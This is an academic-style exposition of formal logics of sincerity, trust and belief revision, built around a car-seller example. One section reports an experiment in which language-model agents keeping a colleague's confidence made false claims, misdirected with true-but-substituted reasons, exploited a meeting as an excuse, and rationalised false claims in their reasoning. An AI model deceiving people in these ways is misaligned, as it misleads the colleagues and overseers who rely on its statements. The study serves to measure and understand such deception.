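An open refusal avoids this problem. If the seller says "I know why he sold the car, but I promised not to tell", the buyer doesn't learn about the illness, but it learns that there is something to ask about elsewhere. The ban in its original form forbids both this refusal and secret silence, because the seller intends the buyer's ignorance in both cases. That is a strong reason not to include the ban in the definition of sincerity. A separate rule of openness could require the speaker to admit that it is withholding something, except where the admission would reveal the secret.

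### Language-model agents with a secret to keep

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) places personal agents, a modern counterpart to Rosenschein's secretary, in a simulated company. Four employees have language-model agents divide two tasks among them. Alice and Carol must take one task each, and one of the tasks involves working with Bob. Both women have told other colleagues, in private messages that their agents can read, that they avoid Bob because of repeated harassment. The agents' instructions forbid them to reveal or hint at what their employee has shared privately, but nobody tells them to deceive. Dan's agent chairs the discussion and presses anyone who refuses a task to name the actual obstacle.

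An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob has four options, which it can combine over the course of the discussion:

- Deceive, by giving a false or misleading reason.
- Disclose the real reason, which breaks the confidence.
- Withhold the reason and keep claiming the other task, which leaves the work unstaffed unless the other agent gives in.
- Concede, which means working with Bob.

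An agent that openly withholds its reason satisfies message sincerity and the belief form, but it breaks the ban, because Dan wants to know the reason and the agent intends him not to find out. Even an agent that concedes breaks the ban if it still intends to keep the secret. If sincerity required openness, no agent in this company could be both sincere and discreet. Taraz and colleagues use the narrower notion and count as honest those agents that avoid factual claims and decline to explain.

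Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times each. Every run had one agent for Alice and one for Carol, and 135 of the 140 agents tried to avoid Bob. Of these 135, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for a task when she had privately said the opposite. Another 66 made no false claim but presented some true consideration as if it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks validly staffed. The researchers tested a single scenario and do not claim that the rates would carry over to others.

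The 66 misdirecting agents resemble speakers of half-truths in that they state something true so that others will draw a false conclusion about their motive. The match is not exact, because Taraz and colleagues define deception by behaviour and do not claim to establish intentions. However, they labelled an agent as misdirecting only when its written reasoning acknowledged the substitution, at least implicitly.

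They also varied the confidentiality instruction. The percentages are shares of the 140 agents at each level.

| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Only misdirected | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Medium | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The instruction to keep a secret was very effective, but the share of agents that avoided deception roughly halved when agents received any such instruction. An agent can follow a confidentiality rule by misleading people, so the rule should be paired with a sincerity rule.

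Keeping a secret also requires nested beliefs. Before posting, agents typically checked a message for explicit names but not for what a reader could infer from it. Some then wrote that the pairing on a task was a hard constraint. This does not name Bob, but everyone in the channel, including Bob, can infer that Alice wants to avoid him.

A further experiment gave Alice's agent an excuse. A colleague asked for a meeting at four o'clock, the only time Bob was free. The agent could accept the colleague's request and then truthfully say that Alice was busy, which would pass a check that only tests whether messages are sincere. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main experiment, but it used this excuse in 8 of 10 runs. The excuse experiment used the strong confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the difference. In a control without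 the wish to avoid Bob, agents usually suggested moving the colleague's meeting, so the meeting was not a real obstacle.

Some false claims could pass such a check too. Of the 41 agents that made false claims in the main experiment, 20 had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false. In 18 of these cases the agent then argued the doubt away, and in 12 it ended up treating the claim as true. If that reasoning reflects what the agent believes, B_a φ may hold when it sends the message. A definition of sincerity for such agents may therefore need to consider how the speaker formed its belief.

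Taraz and colleagues also added an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf to the strong confidentiality prompt. Across five models and 100 agents, this reduced neither the rate of false claims, which stayed at around 30%, nor the rate of misdirection. The number of agents that made a false claim without acknowledging it rose from 9 to 16, a small effect. Even an agent that obeyed the instruction perfectly could have misdirected, since misdirection needs no false statement. To rule that out, the instruction would have to forbid misleading as well as lying, and it could add that the agent may openly decline to give a reason.

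## Trust as belief in the speaker's sincerity, competence and openness

If a buyer expects a seller to mention every fault and the seller mentions none, the buyer will conclude that there are none. Formal accounts of trust describe such expectations as beliefs about the speaker.

The simplest is the expert condition, which Cohen and Levesque define alongside sincerity and helpfulness. Agent b treats agent a as an expert on φ if

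B_b B_a φ → B_b φ

In words, if b believes that a believes φ, then b believes φ too. The condition doesn't involve messages, so the buyer needs some other way to infer the seller's beliefs from the seller's words.

The condition is also too easy to satisfy, because it holds whenever b does not believe that a believes φ. A buyer that has never met the seller, and has no idea what the seller thinks of the battery, therefore treats it as an expert on the battery. Moving the conditional inside the buyer's belief avoids this:

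B_b(B_a φ → φ)

Here b believes that if a believes φ, then φ is true. By axiom K, this belief implies the expert condition, but the converse does not hold. The buyer can also use this stronger belief before the seller says anything, for example to decide whether the seller is worth asking.

### Six properties of a source

The stronger belief is one of six kinds of trust that the computer scientist Robert Demolombe distinguished. He restates four of them in "Graded Trust", a paper for AAMAS's *Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies* (2009), which was part of a conference on autonomous agents. Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, use all six. With a as the source and b as the hearer, they are:

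| Property of a | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | C_ab φ → B_a φ | a believes what it tells b |
| Cooperativity | B_a φ → C_ab φ | a tells b what it believes |
| Competence | B_a φ → φ | what a believes is true |
| Vigilance | φ → B_a φ | a believes what is true |
| Validity | C_ab φ → φ | what a tells b is true |
| Completeness | φ → C_ab φ | a tells b what is true |

To trust a source's sincerity, competence or openness is to believe that the source has that property. Trust in sincerity, for example, is B_b(C_ab φ → B_a φ). Because b's beliefs can be false, its trust can be misplaced. Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, report an earlier definition by Demolombe in which the hearer must *know* that the source is sincere. Under that definition, if knowledge implies truth, nobody could trust an insincere source.

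Sincerity here is message sincerity turned into a conditional, so a source that says nothing counts as sincere. Such a source may still lack cooperativity, which resembles the duty to disclose but describes what a source does rather than what it ought to aim at.

All six properties apply to one proposition at a time. In Amgoud and Demolombe's example, a patient trusts a doctor's competence about one diagnosis but not another. A source can also have a property for φ and lack it for ¬φ. For example, a mechanic who condemns every doubtful battery condemns all the bad ones, so he is vigilant about "the battery is bad". He also condemns some good ones, so he is not competent about that proposition, but he is competent about "the battery is sound". In general, vigilance about φ implies competence about ¬φ. If a vigilant source a believes ¬φ, then by axiom D it does not believe φ. It would believe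 φ if φ were true, so φ is false.

In the running example, the seller at w3 knows that the battery is bad (¬p) but says only that the car was serviced. This seller is competent and vigilant about ¬p, and it is trivially sincere and valid about ¬p because it never says ¬p. It lacks only cooperativity and completeness.

### Believing what the source says

Trust in sincerity and trust in competence together give trust in validity:

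1. b trusts a's sincerity: B_b(C_ab φ → B_a φ).
2. b trusts a's competence: B_b(B_a φ → φ).
3. By axiom K, b trusts a's validity: B_b(C_ab φ → φ).

Amgoud and Demolombe also assume that b notices when a tells it something (C_ab φ → B_b C_ab φ). A hearer that trusts in a's validity therefore believes φ once a has said it. If it trusts only in a's sincerity, it concludes only that a believes φ. If it trusts only in a's competence, it concludes nothing. Amgoud and Demolombe give the example of a patient who thinks that the doctor would recognise cancer but might hide bad news. When this doctor says there is no cancer, the patient does not believe it.

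A hearer can trust in validity without trusting in sincerity. Amgoud and Demolombe describe a doctor who merely passes on a reliable assistant's diagnosis. The patient can believe the diagnosis without thinking that the doctor believes it.

The seller's half-truth about the service misleads the buyer even though the buyer is right to trust the seller's sincerity and competence about q. The buyer's mistake comes from its own rule q → p, so checking whether the seller believes and knows what it says would not have helped.

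### What silence conveys

Trust in vigilance and trust in cooperativity, the two beliefs behind the buyer's inference from silence in the previous section, combine in the same way to give trust in completeness:

1. b trusts a's vigilance: B_b(φ → B_a φ).
2. b trusts a's cooperativity: B_b(B_a φ → C_ab φ).
3. By axiom K, B_b(φ → C_ab φ).

Amgoud and Demolombe assume that b also notices when a does not tell it that φ (¬C_ab φ → B_b ¬C_ab φ). A hearer that trusts in a's completeness then concludes that φ is false (B_b ¬φ). A hearer that trusts only in a's cooperativity concludes that a does not believe φ (B_b ¬B_a φ). In their example, a guard's job is to warn the people in a building when the lift breaks down. If they trust the guard's completeness and get no warning, they infer that the lift is working.

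The buyer at w3 considers w1, w2 and w4 possible. The seller knows the state of the battery in each of them, so the buyer trusts the seller's competence and vigilance. Suppose the buyer also trusts the seller's cooperativity about ¬p. Of the three worlds, the battery is bad only at w4, so the buyer thinks the seller would have warned it there. No warning comes, so the buyer rules out w4. The battery is sound in both remaining worlds, so the buyer believes p, although the battery is bad at w3.

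The next table compares four buyers that start out undecided about the battery and don't have the mistaken rule about servicing. In each case, the seller knows the battery is bad.

| What the buyer trusts | After "the battery is sound" | After silence about the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity and competence about p | believes the battery is sound | stays undecided |
| Cooperativity and vigilance about ¬p | believes the battery is sound | believes the battery is sound |
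| Only cooperativity about ¬p | believes the seller does not think it bad | believes the seller does not think it bad |
| None of these | stays undecided | stays undecided |

The buyer in the second row has no reason to trust the seller's lie that the battery is sound. It believes the battery is sound anyway, because it expects the seller to warn it of a fault and the seller has not done so. The buyer in the third row has no view on the battery but has a false belief about the seller.

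Withholding therefore misleads exactly the hearers that trust in openness. This follows if we assume that hearing nothing removes only the worlds in which b would have heard something. Afterwards, b believes p if and only if no world with a bad battery remains. This holds if and only if, in every world b considered possible beforehand, a bad battery came with a warning, which is trust in completeness about ¬p. The same argument applies to cooperativity and the false belief about the seller. A suspicious buyer misses information when the seller withholds the fault but does not form a false belief.

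A seller who chooses to stay silent, certain that the silence will make a trusting buyer believe p, is insincere about p, like the tax adviser who foresees her client's mistake. Goal sincerity therefore rules out this silence without a separate ban on concealment. A seller who openly refuses to discuss the battery avoids the problem because the buyer no longer expects a warning.

Silence can also convey the opposite. A buyer may think that a seller with a sound battery would say so, B_b(p → C_ab p), and so conclude from silence that the battery is bad. A buyer that also expects the seller to report a bad battery cannot keep both expectations after hearing nothing, since it would have to believe both p and ¬p. Silence is informative only if the hearer knows which of the two facts the source would have reported, as with the guard, who reports breakdowns but not normal service.

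The inference also requires b to notice what it has not been told, which Amgoud and Demolombe justify by assuming perfect communication channels. If the guard sends a warning that never arrives, the residents believe the lift is working, just as if he had withheld the warning. A practical agent also needs to know how long to wait before it treats silence as an answer, but their logic has no operator for time.

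Trust in cooperativity can come from a known duty. Demolombe's AAMAS paper also defines trust in *obedience*, the belief that the source does what it is obliged to do. If the buyer believes that sellers must report the faults they know of, B_b(B_a φ → O C_ab φ), and trusts the seller to obey, B_b(O C_ab φ → C_ab φ), then trust in cooperativity follows by axiom K. A law that requires disclosure can make buyers more vulnerable to a seller that ignores it.

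### Trust that serves a goal

On Demolombe's definitions, the buyer can trust the seller about matters that it doesn't care about. The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone hold that trust also requires a goal. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, formalise their account, on which b trusts a to do an action in order to achieve φ if:

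- b has the goal φ;
- b believes that a is capable of the action;
- b believes that the action will achieve φ if a does it;
- b believes that a intends to do it.

A buyer that trusts the seller to deliver the car wants the car and believes that the seller can deliver it, that delivery will give the buyer the car, and that the seller intends to deliver it. According to Demolombe's AAMAS paper, he and Lorini formalised a very similar definition of trust.

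Castelfranchi and Falcone include the goal in their definition to distinguish trust from mere prediction. The buyer may predict that the seller will repaint its garage, but the buyer does not trust the seller to do so if nothing the buyer wants depends on the result. Andrew Jones, whom Demolombe also discusses, examined concrete cases and concluded that trust can involve a goal but need not. For Jones, the core of trust is a belief that the other agent behaves regularly or conforms to a norm. His view seems to fit sources of information better, because a buyer can judge that the seller is sincere about the tyres before the buyer has any interest in them. The goal matters more when the buyer is about to rely on the seller.

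Applying the goal-based definition to messages requires care in choosing the goal. Leturc and Bonnet take the action to be telling b that φ and its result to be that b believes φ. The buyer would then trust the seller to report a bad battery only if it had the goal of believing that the battery is bad. A better choice is the goal of finding out *whether* it is bad, which Herzig and colleagues' language can express. But having a view is not enough, since a successful lie would also give the buyer a view. The goal must be a true belief one way or the other:

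G_b((φ ∧ B_b φ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ B_b ¬φ))

With this goal, the remaining conditions come close to Demolombe's properties. The seller must be able to give the right answer, which takes competence and vigilance, and must intend to give it, which takes sincerity and cooperativity.

In *A minimal logic of trust*, Herzig gives up this use of the definition to keep the logic simple. Goals in his language concern the physical world, not anyone's beliefs, so the language cannot express the buyer's goal of finding out. He lists removing this restriction as future work.

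Herzig and colleagues also distinguish trust that an agent will act here and now (occurrent trust) from trust that it will act whenever certain conditions hold (dispositional trust). Dispositional trust requires only a goal that the truster might adopt some day. One possible condition is that the trustee believes the truster wants the action done. A buyer might trust a seller in this way to answer questions about faults. If the buyer asks and the seller mentions no fault, the buyer may conclude that there is none, but it draws no conclusion from the seller's silence if it has not asked.

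### Degrees of trust

"The buyer has little trust in the seller's sincerity" could mean that the buyer is unsure whether the seller is sincere, or that the buyer is sure that the seller often isn't. Demolombe's graded trust has a separate level for each:

B_b^g(C_ab φ ⇒_h B_a φ)

Here h is how regularly a believes φ when it says φ, and g is how strongly b believes that the regularity is h. Suppose one dealer has a long record of mostly honest descriptions, while a friend says that another dealer never lies. The buyer may strongly believe that the first is fairly sincere and weakly believe that the second is perfectly sincere. More references would help the buyer with the second dealer, but it would do better to test the battery when dealing with the first.

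Under the ungraded definition, a buyer that is certain the seller will not mention the battery today trivially trusts the seller's sincerity about it, because the buyer considers no world possible in which the seller speaks. Regularity also repairs this weakness, since it covers other occasions when the seller might speak.

The levels are ordered grades and need not be numbers. In Amgoud and Demolombe's system, a conclusion is only as strong as the weakest belief used to reach it. Regularities are harder to combine, because a source may say something true without believing it. Suppose that when the seller says a battery is sound, it believes this 80% of the time, and is then right 90% of the time. Otherwise it is guessing, and is right half the time. If the levels are probabilities, the regularity of the seller's validity is

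0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Multiplying sincerity by competence would give only 0.72, because it leaves out the lucky guesses. Amgoud and Demolombe replace multiplication with the minimum and addition with the maximum, so the rule also works for grades such as "high" and "low". In this example, their rule gives 0.8.

In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi compute a single degree of trust from how strongly the truster believes that the trustee is able and willing and that external conditions are favourable. The truster trusts the trustee if this degree exceeds a threshold, so 0.6 is enough when the threshold is 0.55. A single number is convenient for deciding whether to rely on someone, but one cannot tell from it whether the truster doubts the trustee's honesty or skill.

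### Trust along a chain of sources

If the buyer, b, trusts the seller, a, and the seller trusts a mechanic, c, it does not follow that the buyer trusts the mechanic. Falcone and Castelfranchi give the example of someone who trusts a friend as a doctor and knows that the friend trusts a certain mechanic. If the friend is naive about cars and mechanics often swindle him, the friend's trust is no reason to use the same mechanic.

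Even if all the trust concerns the same task, they require two further beliefs. The buyer must believe that the seller trusts the mechanic, and it must believe that the seller is good at *evaluating* mechanics. Demolombe's definitions give the same result for trust in validity:

1. b believes that a trusts c's validity: B_b B_a(C_ca φ → φ).
2. b trusts a's competence about c's validity: B_b(B_a(C_ca φ → φ) → (C_ca φ → φ)).
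3. By axiom K, b trusts c's validity: B_b(C_ca φ → φ).

The seller does not have to trust the mechanic, as long as the buyer believes the seller does. If the seller says that the mechanic is reliable, trust in the seller's sincerity is enough for step 1 but not for step 2. Leturc and Bonnet likewise show that trust in sincerity does not pass along a chain, using a logic that treats trust as a primitive operator.

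The conclusion in step 3 concerns only what the mechanic tells the *seller*, C_ca φ. The mechanic may be less honest with the buyer. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that willingness often depends on a relationship, such as friendship or gratitude, that a newcomer doesn't share. The buyer has reason to expect the same treatment if the mechanic is honest with anyone who pays, but not if the mechanic is honest only because the seller is a friend. Being trusted can also make someone more reliable, and the buyer's trust may not affect the mechanic as the seller's does.

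An inference from silence can also depend on a chain of agents. If the seller learns of faults only from the mechanic, a warning reaches the buyer only if the mechanic notices the fault and reports it, and the seller believes the report and passes it on. If any of these steps fails, the buyer may wrongly conclude that there is no fault. This can happen even if the seller withheld nothing.

### Distrust and lack of trust

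The accounts differ in how well they separate distrust from a mere lack of trust. A buyer distrusts a seller when it expects the seller to lie, but only lacks trust if it knows nothing about the seller.

| Account | Lack of trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque's expert condition | b thinks a believes φ, but b does not believe φ | no separate definition |
| Demolombe's trust in sincerity | b thinks a might say φ without believing it | b believes that a does not believe the φ it says |
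| Graded trust | b's belief that a is sincere is weak | b believes that a's sincerity has the lowest regularity |
| Falcone and Castelfranchi's degrees | the degree does not exceed the threshold | no separate definition |
| Herzig's goal-based trust | b has the goal but does not believe that a can, will and would thereby achieve it | b has the goal and believes that a could achieve it but will not |

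The entry for distrust in sincerity, as Demolombe defines it, corresponds to B_b(C_ab φ ∧ ¬B_a φ): b believes that a has told it φ without believing φ. Amgoud and Demolombe use this formula as a counterargument to trust in a's sincerity. It applies only once a has spoken. A buyer b that expects insincerity in advance has the conditional belief B_b(C_ab φ → ¬B_a φ), that if a tells it φ, a does not believe φ. Graded trust can express this expectation directly, because sincerity has the lowest regularity when a never believes φ when it says φ.

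Herzig calls lack of trust "mistrust" and describes it as a form of ignorance. Mistrust usually leads an agent to look for more information, whereas distrust leads it to avoid the other party. His formula for mistrust is broader than this description because it also covers every case of distrust. A buyer that believes the seller will not act does not believe that the seller will act, so it meets the formula. So does a buyer that is certain the seller is incompetent, though this buyer is not ignorant and may have no reason to look for more information.

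A hearer can learn more from a speaker it distrusts than from one it merely lacks trust in. Suppose the seller says that the battery is sound. A buyer that merely lacks trust stays undecided. A buyer that distrusts the seller concludes that the seller does not believe the battery is sound. If this buyer also thinks that the seller would recognise a sound battery, B_b(p → B_a p), it concludes that the battery is bad.

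## How a trusting hearer changes its beliefs

The accounts above build trust out of beliefs about the speaker. Other logics give trust an operator of its own, T_ba φ, read "b trusts a on φ", and add axioms for what b believes once a has spoken. An early example is Churn-Jung Liau's BIT (2003), a logic of belief, information acquisition and trust. In the notation used here, its main axiom is:

B_b C_ab φ ∧ T_ba φ → B_b φ

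If b believes that a has told it φ, and b trusts a on φ, then b believes φ. A second axiom, T_ba φ ↔ B_b T_ba φ, makes b aware of its own trust.

In Liau's semantics, each world has a list of propositions on which b trusts a, and T_ba φ is true at a world if φ is on its list. If φ is on the list, every formula logically equivalent to φ must be too, but no other formula has to be. A buyer can therefore trust the seller on both p and ¬p without contradiction. This is useful before asking whether p is true, because the buyer is then ready to believe either answer. Leturc and Bonnet describe a version of BIT with the axiom T_ba φ → T_ba ¬φ for such cases.

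### Trusting a speaker one thinks insincere

Liau's list does not depend on what b believes about a's beliefs. In *Trust, Belief and Honesty*, Pearce and Uridia (2015) construct a model of BIT in which b trusts a on p while believing that a thinks p is false. They call this counter-intuitive. In their model, however, a has not said p, so b's trust may be only a readiness to believe p if a said it.

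The problem is clearer when the seller has spoken. In one model that satisfies Liau's axioms, the battery is sound in world x and bad in world y. The buyer's belief relation and the message relation lead from each world only to itself, while the seller's belief relation leads from both worlds only to y. The buyer trusts the seller on p at both worlds. At x, the seller has told the buyer that the battery is sound, and the buyer believes it. But the buyer also believes that the seller thinks the battery is bad, and so believes that the seller tried to lie and told the truth by accident.

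Pearce and Uridia propose two repairs, each a logic with one new axiom:

- L1: T_ba φ → B_b ¬B_a ¬φ. If b trusts a on φ, b believes that a does not disbelieve φ.
- L2: T_ba φ → B_b B_a φ. If b trusts a on φ, b believes that a believes φ.

Neither axiom guarantees that a actually believes φ, since b may be wrong about a. With axiom D, L2 implies L1. Pearce and Uridia use a weaker logic of belief without D, in which L1 and L2 are independent, but they note that their results would also hold in KD45.

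Both repairs cause a problem if the buyer, before asking about the battery, trusts the seller on both p and ¬p. In KD45, L2 rules this out, because the buyer would have to believe that the seller holds contradictory beliefs. L1 allows it only if the buyer believes that the seller has no view, and then there is little point in asking. The axioms work better if b forms its trust after hearing the message, which is roughly how Pearce and Uridia understand it. Pearce and Uridia also leave out the message operator, and so they leave out Liau's step from trust to believing φ, which depends on it.

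Liau's stronger notion, cautious trust, avoids these difficulties. It requires B_b((C_ab φ → B_a φ) ∧ (B_a φ → φ)), which combines what Demolombe calls trust in sincerity and trust in competence. Pearce and Uridia object that even cautious trust does not imply that b believes a is honest about φ, but their counterexample is the same model, in which a has not said φ. Once b believes that a has said φ, B_b B_a φ and B_b φ both follow by axiom K. Before a speaks, b can consistently have cautious trust in both possible answers.

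### Trust in sincerity alone

Leturc and Bonnet use the operator for something narrower. Their T_ba φ means that b trusts a's *sincerity* about φ, and it obeys five axioms:

- K: T_ba(φ → ψ) → (T_ba φ → T_ba ψ)
- D: T_ba φ → ¬T_ba ¬φ
- T_ba φ → B_b T_ba φ
- ¬T_ba φ → B_b ¬T_ba φ
- S: T_ba φ → B_b B_a φ

Leturc and Bonnet replace Liau's list with an accessibility relation for each ordered pair of agents, so trust works like belief and is closed under logical consequence. To make S valid, they require the trust relation to reach every world reachable by following b's belief relation and then a's. So if φ is true at every world the trust relation reaches, it is true at every world that b thinks a might consider possible. The trust relation may also reach further worlds, so b can believe that a believes φ and still not trust a. They allow this so that an agent can protect itself.

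None of the axioms permits an inference from T_ba φ to φ, or even to B_b φ. Pearce and Uridia give the example of someone at a flea market who accepts that a trader honestly thinks an appliance works, but sees signs of damage and doesn't buy the appliance.

Because sincerity doesn't guarantee truth, b can trust two sources that contradict each other (T_ba φ ∧ T_bc ¬φ), but it can't trust one source on both φ and ¬φ. In BIT, by contrast, a buyer may trust one seller on both p and ¬p, but if it trusted a seller who said p and a mechanic who said ¬p, it would have to believe both.

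### A message as a change to the model

These axioms relate trust to belief at a single moment. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) instead treats a message as an operation that turns one model into another. An announcement of φ is truthful if the speaker believes φ, lying if the speaker believes ¬φ, and bluffing if the speaker believes neither. These are Sakama and colleagues' three kinds of message without the speaker's intentions.

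The operation is the same in all three cases. The speaker's beliefs stay the same, and the hearer's relation loses every link to a world where the speaker does not believe φ. Those worlds remain in the model because, after a successful lie, the hearer has ruled out the actual world.

A credulous hearer treats every announcement as truthful, so after an announcement of φ it believes that the speaker believes φ, at least when φ is a plain fact about the car. Whether it also believes φ depends on whether it thinks the speaker is competent. In the running example, the buyer thinks so at each of the worlds it considers possible (w1, w2 and w4), so only the links to worlds where φ is true remain.

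In the opening example, the seller at w3 says q, "the car was serviced last month", and the buyer is left with only w1 and a false belief in p. If the seller had lied and said p, "the battery is sound", the buyer would have been left with w1 and w2 and would also have believed p. The effect would have been the same if the seller had bluffed by saying p without checking the battery, provided the buyer thought the seller was informed.

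A frank message can mislead this buyer too. If the seller says only that the battery is bad, the buyer keeps w4, where the car has not been serviced. Its rule "if q then p" excludes a serviced car with a bad battery, so it gains a true belief about the battery and a false one about the service.

Suppose the seller says both q and ¬p. Only w3 fits, and the buyer's relation doesn't lead there. No world is left, so B_b φ holds trivially for every φ, and the buyer believes everything, which violates axiom D. To accept the message and stay consistent, the buyer must give up its rule q → p, because q ∧ ¬p is the negation of that rule.

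### Credulous, sceptical and revising hearers

A credulous hearer accepts a message even when doing so makes its beliefs inconsistent. A sceptical hearer, as van Ditmarsch defines it, rejects any message whose negation it already believes, and otherwise behaves like the credulous one. A revising hearer accepts the message and drops any older beliefs that conflict with it.

Revision needs a richer model, in which the hearer ranks worlds by plausibility and believes what is true in all the most plausible ones. The buyer initially ranks w1, w2 and w4 as equally plausible, and w3 as less plausible but not excluded. Suppose that after each message the buyer ranks all the worlds that fit the message above all those that don't, and otherwise keeps its order. The table shows the worlds that determine the buyer's beliefs afterwards.

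| What the seller says | Credulous buyer | Sceptical buyer | Revising buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | w1 | w1 | w1 |
| q and ¬p together | none | w1, w2, w4 | w3 |
| q, then ¬p | none | w1 | w3 |
| ¬p, then q | none | w4 | w3 |

The half-truth in the first row deceives all three buyers because it doesn't conflict with anything they believe. The other rows contain the same two facts in different orders, and only the revising buyer ends up with the truth every time. If the seller mentions the service first, the sceptical buyer concludes that the battery is sound and then rejects the admission that it is bad, so a seller can disclose the fault in full and still deceive this buyer.

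A sceptical hearer can still learn something from a message it rejects. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill have natural numbers that are one apart, and each knows only their own. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Suppose Anne begins by falsely saying that she knows Bill's number. Bill thinks she has 2 or 4. She couldn't know his number in either case, so he rejects the claim. But if she had 4, she would have realised that he couldn't believe her, so he has some reason to think she has 2.

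### Reports from several sources

So far the buyer has accepted or rejected messages without regard to how far it trusts the source. Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel (2014), in *Trust-based belief change*, extend Liau's logic with degrees of trust and belief. Each world has a degree of exceptionality for the hearer, from 0 for the most plausible up to a fixed maximum. The hearer's belief in φ is as strong as the exceptionality of the least exceptional world where φ is false. A message from a source that the hearer doesn't trust on φ changes nothing. For trusted sources they define two policies:

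- Under the *additive* policy, worlds where φ is false become more exceptional by the degree of trust. Worlds where φ is true move down together until the best of them is at 0.
- Under the *compensatory* policy, worlds where φ is true become less exceptional by the degree of trust, but not below 0. Worlds where φ is false become more exceptional by the same amount, unless the hearer already believes ¬φ, in which case they stay where they are.

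Their example is an investor who trusts one stockbroker to degree 3 and another to degree 1. In the next table, a buyer likewise trusts a mechanic to degree 3 and the seller to degree 1 on anything they say about the battery. The buyer starts undecided and has no rule about servicing.

| Reports, in order | Additive policy | Compensatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic: sound. Seller: sound. | sound, strength 4 | sound, strength 4 |
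| Mechanic: bad. Seller: sound. | sound, strength 1 | bad, strength 2 |
| Seller: sound. Mechanic: bad. | bad, strength 3 | undecided |

Under the additive policy, when trusted sources disagree, the hearer believes the last one to speak, however little it trusts that source. This is reasonable if the world may have changed between the reports, but here it lets the seller overrule a better source by speaking after it. The compensatory policy balances the two reports, but the result still depends on their order. When the mechanic speaks second, one degree of trust cancels the seller's report and the policy discards the other two degrees.

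Neither policy accounts for whether reports are independent. If a seller trusted to degree 1 says "the battery is sound" four times, the hearer believes it with strength 4. The result is the same if the seller says it once and three equally trusted friends repeat it. A practical agent would have to discount repetition before applying either policy.

### Sincere mistakes and retraction

Van Ditmarsch calls a speaker mistaken rather than lying if it announces φ and believes φ, but φ is false. In his riddle, Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill lies that he knows hers. Anne infers that he has 1 and sincerely but wrongly announces that she knows his number. She could only have made this mistake if she had 2, so Bill now knows her number, and his earlier claim has become true.

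The definition of message sincerity does not require a speaker to correct such a mistake. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*, consider a legal assistant whose client asks how long she has to appeal. The assistant relies on an outdated rule and answers 30 days, then learns that the limit is 15. Icard and colleagues judge each utterance by what the speaker believed when making it, so the answer was honest and does not later become a lie.

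They prove that a duty of honesty applied in this way never requires a retraction, because the assistant satisfies the duty whether it retracts or stays silent. The earlier utterances were honest and remain so. Staying silent adds no utterance that could be dishonest. To retract, the assistant uses FIPA's "disconfirm", which their model allows only when the speaker disbelieves the earlier statement, so the retraction is honest too.

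Icard and colleagues add a duty of *persistent honesty*. A speaker violates this duty if it told the hearer φ, no longer believes φ, still thinks the hearer finds φ credible, and does not retract φ. A similar rule requires American lawyers to correct false statements of material fact or law that they have made to a tribunal.

This duty is much narrower than a duty to disclose. It applies only to what the speaker itself has asserted, so it needs no test of relevance. It also overlaps with the belief form of goal sincerity, which an assistant already violates if it keeps quiet *so that* the client will go on believing the 30-day figure. Persistent honesty also rules out keeping quiet when the assistant has no goal about what the client believes.

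But the duty doesn't cover inferences. Suppose the seller mentions the service in good faith, believing the battery is sound, and later learns that it is bad. The buyer has drawn a false conclusion from the remark, but the seller still believes what it said, so it has nothing to retract. A speaker that has become unsure of φ is another hard case. It no longer believes φ but can't honestly disconfirm it, so it would have to say that it is no longer certain. Icard and colleagues' program has no undecided speakers, so this case doesn't arise there.

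The new duty, persistent honesty, differs from consequentialism, which permits only the choices with the best total outcome. If the client can still appeal in time, both require the retraction. If the 15 days have already passed, persistent honesty still requires it, but consequentialism permits silence because the harm can no longer be avoided. That last result depends on counting only the harm from the missed deadline, since a client who never hears of the mistake may rely on the same assistant for her next appeal.

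Whether a retraction works also depends on how the hearer changes its beliefs. A credulous client who accepted "30 days" and then hears "not 30 days" no longer considers any world possible, while a sceptical client rejects the correction. Under the compensatory policy, a client who started undecided and trusts the assistant equally on both statements ends up undecided again. A revising client, or one who follows the additive policy, accepts the correction.

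### Losing trust

Suppose the seller told the buyer p, that the battery is sound, and the buyer finds out that it is bad. In Liau's logic, the buyer must stop trusting the seller on p, because it believes the seller told it p and would have to believe p if it still trusted the seller on it. This holds whether the seller lied or was mistaken. In Leturc and Bonnet's logic, the discovery alone does not force the buyer to stop trusting the seller. They prove B_b B_a φ → ¬T_ba ¬φ, so the buyer loses trust in the seller's sincerity about p if it concludes that the seller believes ¬p.

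If a speaker changes its mind, that theorem has to specify when the speaker held the belief. After the assistant retracts "30 days", the client believes that the assistant believes "not 30 days", and so can't trust its sincerity about "30 days", even though the assistant was sincere when it said so. The hearer should judge sincerity by what the speaker believed when it spoke, as Icard and colleagues do.

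A false statement shows that the speaker was insincere or mistaken, but doesn't show which. The hearer should lower its trust in the speaker's sincerity if it thinks the speaker was insincere, or in the speaker's competence if it thinks the speaker was mistaken.

| What the buyer finds out about the seller | Trust to lower | Trust that can stay |
|---|---|---|
| It believed the battery was sound | competence | sincerity |
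| It knew the battery was bad and said it was sound | sincerity | competence |
| It had not checked and said the battery was sound | sincerity | competence where it does check |
| It knew the battery was bad and mentioned only the service | openness, and the sincerity of its goals | message sincerity and competence |

In the last case, the buyer can keep believing the seller's literal statements but should stop drawing conclusions from what the seller leaves out. It should also give up its rule about servicing, because the rule would mislead it again with an honest seller.

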